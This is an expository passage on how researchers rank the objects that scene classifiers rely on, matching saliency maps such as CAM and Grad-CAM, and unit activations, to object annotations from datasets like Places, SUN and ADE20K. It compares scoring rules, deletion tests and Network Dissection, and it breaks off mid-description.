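# Interpreting scene classifiers by matching activation maps to object annotations

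## What does it mean to say that a scene classifier uses an object?

A scene classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a category of place, such as bedroom, street or kitchen. The classifiers that researchers have examined most closely are convolutional neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers (weights) tuned by training on labelled photographs. No one writes a rule for "bedroom" into such a network, and researchers can't find one simply by reading the weights after training.

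Researchers use an indirect method to find which objects a scene classifier uses. They compute a saliency map, which rates each location in an image by its importance to the classifier's score for a category. They lay the map over the image, in which a person has outlined and named the objects, and note which objects fall where the map is high. Repeating this over many bedroom images gives an object ranking, a list of object classes ordered by how strongly they coincide with the high regions. A bed at the top of the list suggests that the classifier uses beds to recognise bedrooms. How good this evidence is depends on what "uses" means, because the word covers several claims that are easily confused.

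### Scene categories and the datasets

An object category, such as chair or dog, names a thing in a picture, while a scene category names the surroundings. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) limits scenes to spaces that a human body would fit into. It gives the example of an elevator, which is an object in ImageNet, a collection for object recognition, but a place in the Places collection. A picture in the elevator category may show the door, the interior or the lobby, depending on where the photographer stood.

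The parts of a bedroom are themselves objects with ordinary names. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) lists the bed, a side table, a lamp, a cabinet, the walls, the floor and the ceiling. Most of these also appear in other kinds of room, and people arrange them fairly freely. Scenes are convenient for interpretation because the names of their objects provide a ready vocabulary to try out, whereas the parts of a face that a network uses may be fragments without a name.

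Training a scene classifier takes many photographs with scene labels, and ranking objects takes photographs with object annotations (outlines and names). The Places dataset supplies the scene labels. Zhou and colleagues searched the web for each category name combined with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", then paid crowd workers to accept or reject each candidate. The dataset contains 10,624,928 images in 434 categories. Two subsets, Places205 (about 2.5 million images in 205 categories) and Places365-Standard (1.8 million in 365), are standard training sets. Some categories lack clear boundaries. A field can gradually give way to a forest, and the compilers found 53 pairs of categories that their workers confused, including pond and lake.

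The object annotations come from two other datasets, SUN and ADE20K. Places took its list of categories from SUN (short for Scene UNderstanding), which is older. SUN contains 8,220 fully annotated images from the 205 categories of Places205. It shares no images with Places, so a network trained on Places has not seen them before. ADE20K is richer. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single expert outlined everything in some 25,000 images, with an average of 19.5 objects per image and 2,693 classes of object and "stuff" (shapeless regions such as sky). The current release has 25,574 training and 2,000 validation images, according to the download page of MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosts it. Some ADE20K images came from Places, so a Places-trained network may already have trained on a few of them.

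Even careful annotations are noisy. When the ADE20K expert redid 61 images after six months, she or he gave 82.4% of the pixels the same name as before, but labeled one patch of ground "snow" in one round and "ground" in the other. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels. The one who disagreed less differed mainly by leaving objects out. This noise affects any object ranking based on the annotations. For example, an object that nobody outlined cannot appear in the ranking.

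### From image to class score

Places-CNN, the network in the 2014 paper, is small by later standards. It takes in an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. The sums from one filter form a 55 × 55 map of activations, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern. A filter and its map together make up one channel, or unit, of the layer.

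Later layers do the same to the maps of the layer before, so their filters match patterns of patterns. Pooling steps in between shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After five convolutional layers there are 256 units, and a last pooling step leaves each with a map of 6 × 6 cells. Two further layers of 4,096 numbers each then mix the values from all positions. The final layer computes one class score per category as a weighted sum,

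s(c) = b(c) + Σⱼ w(c, j) · h(j),

where h(j) is the j-th of the 4,096 numbers in the layer before, w(c, j) is its weight for category c, and b(c) is a constant. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all categories. Its answer is the category with the highest score, and for Places-CNN that answer matched the label on 50.0% of test images. Saliency methods usually start from the score and not the probability, because the probability of "bedroom" can rise merely because the score for "living room" fell.

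Each cell in a unit's map depends on only part of the input image, its receptive field. The architecture sets the field's maximum size. In Places-CNN, this grows from a square 19 pixels wide after the first pooling step to one 195 pixels wide after the last, which is most of the image's width. The part of the field that noticeably affects the activation is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured it by covering an 11 × 11 pixel patch at about 5,000 positions in each of the images that activated a unit most, and recording how much the activation changed. For the last pooling layer, the average width was 72 pixels. An area that wide can still include a pillow, the headboard behind it and part of a lamp, so a high activation over the pillow may be caused by the headboard or the lamp instead.

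Saliency maps fall into three families. Activation-based methods add up the unit maps of a late layer, giving more weight to units that contribute more to the category's score; the class activation map (CAM) is the best-known example. Gradient-based methods calculate how sensitive the class score is to tiny changes in each pixel or activation. Perturbation-based methods cover or alter parts of the image and measure how the score changes.

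### Frequent, diagnostic, used

Someone who calls the bed an "informative object" for bedrooms may mean that most bedrooms have a bed, that a room with a bed is most likely a bedroom, or that the network's output depends on the bed. The first two are facts about photographs, and anyone with an annotated dataset can work them out without running a network.

Psychologists already distinguish an object's frequency in a scene category from its diagnosticity of that category. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, measured both after having 48,167 objects outlined and named in 3,499 photographs from 16 scene categories. Frequency is the share of a category's images that contain the object, P(object | category). Diagnosticity is the probability that an image belongs to the category given that it contains the object, P(category | object). Her figures for bedrooms show how much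 the two can differ.

| Object | Frequency in bedrooms | Diagnosticity for bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Pillow | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Window | 0.70 | at most 0.42 |
| Nightstand | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Headboard | at most 0.39 | 1.00 |

The "at most" entries are inferred from Greene's top-ten lists, which don't include window or headboard. Pillows have low diagnosticity because 83% of living rooms have them too. The true value for windows is probably far below the bound. Based on the window frequencies she lists for nine of the 16 categories, about one in eight pictures with a window would show a bedroom if all categories had equally many images.

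Walls are the extreme case. They are the only object that occurs in all 16 categories, so they are nearly useless for telling the categories apart. Yet "wall" is not among the ten most frequent labels for bedrooms. Since few bedroom photographs can lack a wall, the most likely explanation is that the annotators often did not outline one.

Diagnosticity also depends on which categories are compared. Greene's other 15 categories don't include hospital rooms, but Places does, so a bed is weaker evidence for "bedroom" in Places than 0.99 suggests. Nearly a quarter of her labels occur only once, which makes each of them perfectly diagnostic of the category it appeared in, so she reports diagnosticity only for objects with at least ten instances. Her alternative measure, mutual information, is how much knowing whether an object is present reduces uncertainty about the category. On that measure,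 "sky" is among the ten most informative objects for bedrooms, because a picture with sky in it is rarely a bedroom. A saliency map can't highlight sky that isn't in the picture, so an object ranking based on such maps will miss this kind of evidence even if the network relies on it.

Neither statistic shows whether a network uses the object. Here, a network uses beds if changing only the bed in an image changes the class score. A diagnostic object can fail this test because the image contains other evidence of the category. Greene trained a simple classifier on six summary statistics of the outlined regions, including their number, their average size and how evenly they were spaced, without telling it which object each region contained. It assigned 61% of images to the correct category out of 16, compared with 6.25% expected from guessing.

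Conversely, an object that is poor evidence alone may be useful when combined with others. The most common object in a category had an average diagnosticity of 0.35, while the most common group of five objects had 0.78. A network could therefore use windows to recognize bedrooms even though windows are common in many kinds of scenes.

### What people use

Experiments on human vision show the same gap between the objects that are diagnostic in the data and the objects that observers rely on. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, cut one object out of each of 240 photographs, pasted it on plain grey and asked people which of 16 kinds of place it came from. People were right 73.3% of the time when they saw the object for one second, and 52.6% when they saw it for a twentieth of a second. The best predictors of success were the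 object's frequency in the category and its specificity, which Greene calls diagnosticity.

The authors measured specificity and frequency in two ways, by counting objects in annotated images, including those in ADE20K, and by asking participants for ratings. The ratings predicted performance better, but correlated only weakly with counts from the full ADE20K dataset (0.33 for specificity and 0.29 for frequency). People categorised scenes by what they assumed about objects. A network learns its associations from its own training images, so counts from a different dataset may describe those associations no better than they describe people's assumptions.

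This research also separates diagnostic objects from anchor objects. An anchor is a large, usually fixed object that predicts which smaller objects are nearby and where. For example, a sink predicts soap on it and a mirror above it. Many anchors are also diagnostic, so the two are easy to confuse, but in Wiesmann and Võ's data anchor status added nothing to the prediction of accuracy once diagnosticity was in the model. Kallmayer and Võ (2024), in *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization*, found the same split using real photographs and computer-generated rooms. Images with more diagnostic objects were easier to categorise, while anchors had no detectable effect on categorisation but made rooms look real. So, at least for people, an object can be large, central to the layout and surrounded by related things without being the evidence for the category. A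 bed can be a misleading example because it has all of these properties and is also diagnostic.

### What knowing the decision rule would require

A scene classifier's decision rule is the function it computes from images to categories, over all possible images and not only those in some dataset. Its builders have the weights, so in one sense they already have the rule, but they lack a description of it that is short enough to understand and accurate enough to predict what the network will do.

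Suppose one classifier answers "bedroom" whenever there is a bed, and another whenever there is a nightstand. On a set of photographs in which every bedroom has both objects and no other room has either, the two classifiers give identical answers, so counting their errors can't distinguish them. Editing the photographs can. Removing only the bed from a bedroom changes the first classifier's answer but not the second's, while adding a nightstand to a kitchen changes only the second's. Knowing which rule a classifier follows means being able to predict its answers in such cases.

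Matching human accuracy on ordinary photographs is a much weaker achievement. Greene found that a classifier working from lists of the objects in each scene was about as accurate as human observers but made markedly different mistakes.

A single edit is seldom enough to show whether a classifier uses an object. A network might label a scene "bedroom" if it detects either a bed or a nightstand. In an image with both, removing only the bed would leave the label unchanged, even though the network's rule includes beds. Removing an object may also lower the label's score without changing the label, so use is a matter of degree. Any edit also disturbs the image, so its effect needs to be compared with that of another edit of the same kind.

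In *The role of anchor objects in scene function understanding*, Müller Karoza, Wiesmann and Võ (2025) showed people computer-rendered rooms with one object missing and asked whether an action suited the room. For "sleeping" in a bedroom, the missing object was the bed (the anchor tied to the action), the wardrobe (an unrelated anchor) or a bookshelf (a random object). Across all the rooms, answers were slower and less accurate when the anchor tied to the action was missing, while removing an unrelated anchor made no more difference than removing a random object. Participants judged what one can do in a room, not what kind of room it is, so the result does not carry over to scene categories, but the same design can be used to test a classifier. A claim that a network uses beds requires comparing the class score with the bed removed to the score with the wardrobe removed.

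## How is a saliency map turned into a ranking of objects?

The class activation map (CAM) is the easiest saliency map to start with because its values add up exactly to the class score, which is not true of many other maps. With any map, researchers must decide how high a value must be to count and how to score an object that lies only partly inside the highlighted region. These decisions can change the ranking of objects for the same map.

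### The class activation map

A CAM divides the class score among the cells of a coarse grid over the image. The division can't be exact for Places-CNN, because two of its layers mix values from all positions before the network computes its scores. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) removed such layers from several well-known networks. The altered networks average each unit's map over its cells (global average pooling) and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages.

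Let f(k, i) be the activation of unit k in cell i, and w(c, k) the weight of that unit for category c. Adding up the cells instead of averaging them only multiplies every score by the same number. Leaving that factor aside, the class score is

s(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) · Σᵢ f(k, i).

The order of addition makes no difference, so the sum over cells can move to the front:

s(c) = Σᵢ M(c, i), where M(c, i) = Σₖ w(c, k) · f(k, i).

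The CAM for category c consists of the numbers M(c, i), one per cell. The constant b(c) from the Places-CNN formula is missing because Zhou and colleagues set it to zero, which they say had little or no effect on accuracy.

Suppose a network has two units and a grid of four cells. The first unit has a weight of 2 for "bedroom" and an activation of 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second has a weight of −1 and an activation of 2 in both the top right and bottom left cells and 0 elsewhere. Each unit's activations sum to 4, so the score for "bedroom" is 2 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 4. The CAM has 8 in the top left cell, 0 in the bottom right, and −2 in each of the other two, which count against "bedroom" because their values are negative. The four values also add up to 4.

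Each category has its own weights, so it has its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map was high over the rounded top, while the "palace" map was high over the flat part below.

Getting the exact sum makes the network less accurate. On ImageNet's 1,000 object categories, the share of images for which the network's first answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. The grid is also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in both networks, so researchers interpolate between cells to enlarge it to the size of the image.

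The type of pooling affects how much of an object the map covers. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging rewards a network for responding to the whole object, whereas keeping only the maximum rewards it for finding one distinctive part. They trained GoogLeNet both ways and drew boxes around objects from the resulting maps. The two versions classified about equally well, but the one with averaging located objects with somewhat fewer errors (43.0% against 45.3%, allowing five guesses). This small difference would carry over to a ranking based on how much of each object the map covers.

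### Networks without the right architecture

Grad-CAM produces a similar map without altering or retraining the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the fixed weight w(c, k) with a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change for a tiny increase in an activation. They average this gradient over the n cells of a unit's map to get the unit's weight:

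α(c, k) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ∂s(c)/∂f(k, i).

The map is then the weighted sum of the units, with negative values set to zero:

G(c, i) = max(0, Σₖ α(c, k) · f(k, i)).

In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is the same in every cell and proportional to w(c, k), so Grad-CAM's map differs from CAM's only in scale and in having its negative values set to zero. Grad-CAM removes these values to keep only evidence in favour of the category. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered other things as well and located objects less accurately.

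In other networks the gradient varies from cell to cell and is valid only for small changes, so the map's values need not add up to the class score. Averaging the gradient can also remove a unit from the map. If more activation raises the score in the left half of the image and lowers it equally in the right half, the average is zero. But users keep the original network and its accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues' boxes were about as good as CAM's, slightly better with one guess allowed and slightly worse with five.

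Vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, are harder to fit into this scheme. A transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a process called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of the others. Standard versions also have an extra token that belongs to no patch, and they classify the image using only that token.

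Vision transformers have no single equivalent of a unit map. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify six places in each layer where a researcher could take the activations. The researcher must also choose a layer and decide whether to use the gradients at the extra token or their average over the patches. For one standard model, ViT-B/16, these choices allow well over 100 plausible maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues computed many of them for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps were high over the dog, some were high over its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. In the last layer, maps weighted by the patches' gradients could be nearly blank, because the patches no longer affect the score at that point.

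The photograph shows that "Grad-CAM on a transformer" doesn't identify a single map, though one photograph can't show which choice is best, and the authors don't claim that it does. An inverted map would put the most important objects at the bottom of a ranking. Researchers who tried several maps and kept the one with the most sensible ranking would be selecting for their own expectations. Current practice makes this hard to detect. In April 2026, Wall and colleagues collected 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had explicitly adapted the method.

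Models that relate images to text can also act as scene classifiers. For example, CLIP encodes an image and a caption separately and computes how well they match, so the match with "a photo of a bedroom" can serve as the class score. Grad-ECLIP adapts gradient-based maps to CLIP, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes in its review of saliency methods. Other models, such as BLIP, let the words of the caption attend to the patches of the image, which gives a separate map for each word. In an example by Wall and colleagues, the choices of word and layer each changed the map substantially. An object ranking for such a model therefore also depends on the caption's wording.

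Researchers continue to propose alternatives. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) cites recent variants such as DiffCAM, which uses differences between features, and MetaCAM, which combines several maps. Relevance propagation, a separate family of methods, passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) presents one such method.

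### The SUN ranking

Zhou and colleagues used CAMs to identify what they called "informative objects" for scene categories. They took ten SUN categories with at least 200 fully annotated images each, 4,675 images in total. For each category, they trained a linear support vector machine to separate its images from those of the other nine, using the pooled unit maps of their altered GoogLeNet as inputs. The classifier's score is therefore a weighted sum of pooled maps, so the CAM derivation applies with the classifier's weights in place of the network's own.

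They then computed the map for each image's predicted category and listed the six objects that most often overlapped areas of high activation. They printed this list beside the six objects that appear most often in the category.

| Dining room: overlap with high activation | Dining room: frequency | Bathroom: overlap with high activation | Bathroom: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 0.96 | Wall 0.99 | Sink 0.84 | Wall 1.00 |
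| Chair 0.85 | Chair 0.98 | Faucet 0.80 | Floor 0.85 |
| Chandelier 0.80 | Floor 0.98 | Countertop 0.80 | Sink 0.77 |
| Plate 0.73 | Table 0.98 | Toilet 0.72 | Faucet 0.74 |
| Vase 0.69 | Ceiling 0.75 | Bathtub 0.70 | Mirror 0.62 |
| Flowers 0.63 | Window 0.73 | Towel 0.54 | Bathtub 0.56 |

The most striking difference is that walls and floors, which are in nearly every image, are missing from the overlap lists. Chandeliers, plates, toilets and towels take their place. So the maps reflect more than how common objects are, and most of the objects on the overlap lists are ones a person would also call typical of the room.

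The numbers in the overlap lists are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define them. They can't be shares of all bathroom images, since the sink's value is 0.84 but only 77% of bathrooms contain a sink. Countertops have a value of 0.80, but they aren't among the six most frequent objects, so at most 56% of bathrooms have one. The values may instead be shares of the images that contain the object, or of the images that the classifier labelled as bathrooms. The rule for counting an overlap is also unclear. An area around a sink nearly always includes some wall, so if any contact counted, walls would probably be near the top. The rule presumably required more than contact, but the paper gives no minimum.

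The experiment also differs from an analysis of a scene classifier such as Places-CNN. The units came from a network trained to recognise objects in 1.3 million ImageNet images, and only the ten sets of weights on top of them were learned from scenes. The units still carry a lot of information about scenes, since a linear classifier using them correctly labelled 51.3% of images in a separate test with 397 scene categories. But training on objects may have produced many units for things like tables and few for things like walls, which would favour tables in the ranking whatever the scene. A network trained on scenes from the start could produce a different list.

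The classifiers were interpreted on the same photographs they were trained on, with no separate test set, so some of the high activation may reflect chance features of those photographs. The paper also shows lists for only two of the ten categories and doesn't explain how they were chosen. The SUN ranking is best read as showing that the procedure can give sensible results.

### How the scoring rule changes the order

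The ranking depends heavily on how overlap is defined. For example, suppose an image of a dining room is divided into 100 cells, of which a wall covers 40, the floor 35, a table 20 and a chandelier 5. The highlighted region has 20 cells, of which 8 are wall, 8 are table and 4 are chandelier.

| | Wall | Floor | Table | Chandelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the image | 40 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
| Cells in the highlighted region | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
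| Share of the region | 40% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of the object that is highlighted | 20% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Present in the region | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Intersection over union | 15% | 0% | 25% | 19% |

The wall and the table tie for first place when objects are ranked by how much of the region they cover. The chandelier leads by a wide margin when they are ranked by the fraction of the object that lies inside the region. All three tie if only presence counts. The table ranks first by intersection over union, a standard measure of overlap that divides the number of cells shared by the object and the region by the number of cells that belong to either.

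These rules measure different things, so none of them is the correct one. Share of the region describes what the highlighted area consists of. It favours large objects, since a region placed at random would contain more wall than chandelier. Share of the object corrects for this. A random region of 20 cells would cover 20% of every object on average, so the wall's 20% is what chance would give, while the table's share is twice that and the chandelier's is four times. Presence ignores area within an image, but over many images it becomes a frequency, which favours objects that appear in most of the images and are large enough for the region to touch.

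However, correcting for size makes the results for small objects less reliable. On a 14 × 14 grid, a chandelier may fill only one or two cells, so a slight shift in the map can easily change its share from 0 to 100%. Enlarging the map also spreads each cell's value over its neighbours, and a cell's activation may come from something elsewhere in its receptive field.

The ranking also depends on the threshold. If a lower threshold enlarges the region to 50 cells, it might contain 20 cells of wall, 7 of floor, 18 of table and all 5 of the chandelier. The wall now leads alone by share of the region, with 40% against 36% for the table. The table is now close behind the chandelier by share of the object, with 90% against 100%. If the threshold falls until the region fills the image, the first rule ranks objects by area and the second gives every object 100%.

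Zhou and colleagues highlighted everything above 20% of a map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues everything above 15%. Both chose these values for drawing boxes around objects, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a ranking. A threshold relative to the maximum also produces regions of very different sizes, because a map with one sharp peak gives a small region and a flat map gives a large one. Selecting a fixed percentage of pixels keeps the size constant, but an image with little evidence for the category gets as large a region as one with plenty.

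The result also depends on how images are combined. Suppose the region covers 4 of a chandelier's 5 cells in one image and 9 of 45 in a close-up. Averaging the two shares gives 50%. Adding up the cells first gives 13 out of 50, or 26%, because the close-up has more chandelier cells and so counts for more.

With a CAM, researchers can rank objects without a threshold by adding up the map's values inside each object's outline. The values of all cells add up to the class score, so each object's sum is the part of the score that falls on it. The sum includes negative values, so an object can count against a category. This method still favours large objects unless the researcher divides by area, and with Grad-CAM the sum is no longer exactly the object's part of the score.

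### A segmentation model instead of annotators

The SUN ranking relied on hand-drawn outlines. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert (2019), in *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization*, had no object annotations for their photographs, so they used a segmentation model to label objects automatically. They trained networks to tell street photographs of Tokyo from those of Pittsburgh, using about 76,000 images of each city. For every test image, they computed a Grad-CAM map and kept the pixels above a threshold. The segmentation model, trained on ADE20K, then assigned each pixel to one of 150 object classes.

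Their score for an object p in city c is a ratio of pixels:

R(c, p) = highlighted pixels of p ÷ all pixels of p,

where both counts run over all the images of the city. This is the share of the object, with the pixels added up before dividing. The authors interpret 0 as not discriminative and 1 as very discriminative. Skyscrapers and ground stood out only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo.

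The ratio is hard to interpret without the size of the highlighted region. If a region covers 60% of an image, an average object has a ratio of 0.6 even when the map has nothing to do with objects. For Tokyo, two deeper networks had higher ratios than two shallow ones for every object, which the paper interprets as a sign that deeper networks learn more meaningful features. But larger highlighted regions would also raise every ratio, and the paper notes that one of the deeper networks, ResNet18, highlights wider areas. Comparing each network's ratios with the share of the image it highlights would separate the two explanations.

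The segmentation model adds its own errors. The objects plotted for these street scenes include "ceiling" and "floor", probably because some pixels are mislabelled, although covered walkways could explain part of this.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the results depend on the network. They used VGG11, ResNet18 and two shallow networks of their own design, which reached accuracies of 99.98%, 99.96%, 99.31% and 98.18%, respectively. These accuracies may be inflated, because each dataset contains many photographs taken from the same spot in different directions, and Shi and colleagues don't report keeping these together when they divided the images into training and test sets. Each city also came from a separate dataset, so any difference in how the two cities were photographed could have made them easier to tell apart.

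The difference between two networks was measured by scaling each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaging the absolute difference between their maps over all pixels and test images. Different architectures differed by 0.31 to 0.45, and the same architecture trained again from a new random start differed by 0.23 to 0.27. For comparison, two maps of independent random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would differ by 0.33 on average, though the values in real maps are not spread so evenly.

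Networks that label nearly every image identically can have very different maps, and even retraining a network changes its maps considerably. The pixel ratios were more stable, presumably because summing over thousands of images cancels some of the variation. They stayed similar after retraining but differed between architectures. A ranking may therefore hold when one architecture is retrained but not for another architecture that is equally accurate.

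### People naming what is highlighted

A segmentation model can only label the classes it knows. Researchers can instead show people the highlighted areas and ask what is there. Li, Peng and colleagues (2017) did a simple version of this with aerial photographs in *What do We Learn by Semantic Scene Understanding for Remote Sensing imagery*. They looked at the CAMs of 20 images from each of 22 categories and counted the maps that highlighted more than one object. In 15 of the categories, 80% of the maps did so. For a beach, the map highlighted the coast, the sand and the waves. This suggests that classifiers rarely depend on a single object, but the count can't produce a ranking without consistent names for the objects.

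In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) systematically collected names for the things in salient areas. They considered segmentation models too coarse because a classifier may depend on an ambulance's stripe or flashing light, while one model they tried labelled the entire ambulance as a bus. Their maps come from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of the class score over several noisy copies of an image. Annotators draw boxes around the things in the salient areas and describe each by type and attribute, such as "cross" and "blue". Software then merges spelling variants and synonyms. The merging mostly worked, although it grouped the antennae of lobsters with words for network equipment.

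The result is a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept, and a 1 wherever the concept appeared in the salient area. A chi-squared test is used to discard concepts that have no significant association with the classifier's answers, and the rest are ranked by Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images "bathroom" and 100 "dining room". If annotators name a sink in the salient areas of 80 of the bathrooms and none of the dining rooms, and a wall in 60 of each, V is 0.82 for the sink and 0 for the wall.

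This rule uses only the presence of objects, but unlike the rules in the dining-room example, it compares categories. It removes walls, however large, because they are salient in every category. The table can also include columns for combinations of objects and for absences, such as "no sky". The absence columns partly recover evidence from missing objects, which a ranking within a single image can't include. However, "no sky" means only that nobody named sky in the salient area, so the image may have no sky or a sky that was not salient.

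Balayn and colleagues tried the method on classifiers of pedestrians' gender, of three kinds of aquatic animal (lobster, great white shark and tench), and of ambulances and vans. They checked it by planting clues in the training images. In one test, they stamped the date in white on photographs of women and in yellow on photographs of men. The method ranked a yellow date element first, with a V of 0.96, and it found the planted clues in all four such tests. In another test, "coat" also reached significance, with a V of 0.19, because coats appeared next to the stamped text. They therefore treat concepts with a V below 0.2 with suspicion. However, the planted clues were unusually clear-cut, and an object that always appears beside the real clue in a scene could score much higher than "coat" did.

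The level of detail in the object labels can reverse the ranking. In the test with aquatic animals, the separate parts of the shark scored about 0.65 or less, below "blue water" at 0.75. Merging the parts into "shark" gave a score of 0.83, above the water. Ranking the objects in a bedroom involves the same choice between one label for the whole "bed" and separate labels for "pillow", "mattress" and "headboard".

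The method required a moderate amount of annotation. Annotating 300 images was enough to find nearly all the concepts with V above 0.2 that appeared in a reference set of 400, and 100 images were enough for those above 0.4. Paid crowd workers found most of the expected concepts, but at the finest level of detail only 48% of their concepts matched those of trained annotators. Much of the mismatch came from word choice, such as "oyster" or "shrimp" where the trained annotators wrote "shellfish". These figures apply to tasks with two or three categories, and a classifier with hundreds of scene categories would probably need many more images.

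### Testing the highlighted objects

The SUN and city rankings describe where the maps are high, but neither study tests whether those areas matter to the classifier. Durrieu, Hurter and colleagues (2026) added such a test in *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*. They trained a ResNet50 on about 33,000 street-level photographs per country to tell whether an image came from France, India or Japan. It reached 87.4% accuracy on test images. They analysed 600 further images with four kinds of saliency map: Grad-CAM, its refinement Grad-CAM++, SmoothGrad and Score-CAM. Instead of gradients, Score-CAM uses the class scores that the network computes when the image is masked with each unit's map.

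They kept a fixed percentage of the pixels with the highest saliency, and chose that percentage on separate validation images. To divide the scene into objects, they compared three versions of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects without needing a fixed list of classes. MobileSAM is a lightweight version and SAM2 is a later one. SAM3 also accepts names of things to look for, and they gave it about 200 concepts that a language model had extracted from a guidebook for GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a photograph was taken.

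Each segment gets a score from three quantities: the fraction of it that overlaps the high pixels, its average saliency, and the saliency at its geometric centre. The score is their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so one low value pulls the whole score down. A car with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.76, but would score 0.36 if the value at its centre were 0.1. Including the centre value penalises curved or hollow objects, such as a bending guard rail, whose centre may lie outside the object. The method discards low-scoring segments and near-duplicates, and turns the rest into slightly enlarged rectangular crops.

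The deletion test covers all of an image's crops and measures how far accuracy falls. The insertion test covers everything except the crops and measures how much accuracy remains. The baseline for both tests is random crops of similar size and total area, repeated ten times per image. With every kind of map and every segmentation model, covering the selected crops lowered accuracy more than covering random ones, and keeping only the selected crops preserved more of it.

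Matching the area is essential, because covering more of an image usually does more harm. The comparison between segmentation models doesn't control for area. The authors attribute SAM2's poor result in the deletion test to its few segments, which covered less of the image. SAM3 produced many more segments and did better in both tests, but its advantage may reflect area more than the quality of the outlines.

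The tests support using saliency maps to find informative areas, but they provide little evidence about particular objects. Since the authors covered all the crops at once, a large drop in accuracy can't be attributed to a single object, such as a car or a road sign. The segments are also unlabeled, so the method ranks pieces within each image and doesn't produce a list of object classes for Japan. The authors found vehicles, walls, street signs and road markings among the crops, along with fragments of larger structures and shapeless patches. Random crops are also an easy comparison, because many will contain mostly empty sky or road. A stricter test would cover one named object at a time and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from covering an object of similar size in a low-saliency area.

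## Which objects do the network's internal units respond to?

A CAM adds up the maps of many units, so it can show that the area around a bed raised the score for "bedroom" without showing which units were active there. Researchers can also compare each unit's map with object annotations over thousands of images, and name the unit after the object that best matches the areas where its activation is high. The name does not depend on the scene category, since the same lamp unit may be active in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies. Connecting the unit to a particular decision takes a further step.

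### Workers naming units

In their 2014 study of Places-CNN, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers name the units. For each unit, workers saw the active regions of the 60 images that activated it most. They described in their own words what the regions had in common and marked the images that didn't fit. They also said whether the description referred to a colour or simple shape, a material, a surface such as road, a part of an object, a whole object or a scene. Each task included three images that clearly didn't belong, which workers had to mark before they could submit.

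A unit's precision is the share of images that fit its name. The comparison of layers included only units with a precision above 75%, about 60% of the units in each layer. Early layers had more units for colours and simple shapes, and later ones had more for objects and scenes. In the last pooling layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, and often several units detected the same object. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. Places-CNN was trained without object labels, so these units arose from learning scene categories. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet, which has many animal categories, had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs.

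The network might form units for the objects it sees most often, or for those that best tell scenes apart. The measure of how informative an object class is was the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative class, based on the SUN annotations. Across object classes, the number of units correlated 0.54 with the object's frequency in SUN and 0.84 with this measure of informativeness. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit accounts for 29% of the variation in the number of units using frequency and 71% using informativeness.

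This is fairly good evidence that training on scenes favours diagnostic objects over merely common ones. However, the object frequencies come from SUN, not from the photographs that Places-CNN trained on, and a few objects with many units, such as buildings, can strongly affect a correlation.

Both correlations compare object classes rather than individual photographs, so neither shows that a unit drives a given decision. Even if the network has six lamp units because lamps help to identify several kinds of room, those units may be inactive or outweighed by others when it labels a particular photograph "bedroom". The number of lamp units doesn't show how the later layers combine them. The units' names are also less certain than they look, because workers saw only the strongest activations, while the later layers also receive moderate ones.

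The other 115 units, 45% of the layer, did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units had not finished learning, or that they represent textures or parts of objects. The researchers accept that the network may combine such representations with those of whole objects.

### Network Dissection

Asking people to name every unit is slow, and different people choose different words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the naming in *Network Dissection*. They merged several annotated datasets, including ADE20K and Pascal, into one called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts. These cover objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

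The method first runs every Broden image through the network and records the activations of unit k at every location. It then sets a threshold T(k) for that unit, chosen so that only 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset exceed it. Next, it enlarges each map to the size of the annotations and keeps the locations above the threshold. This gives a mask M(k, x) for each image x, which the method compares with L(c, x), the annotated area of concept c:

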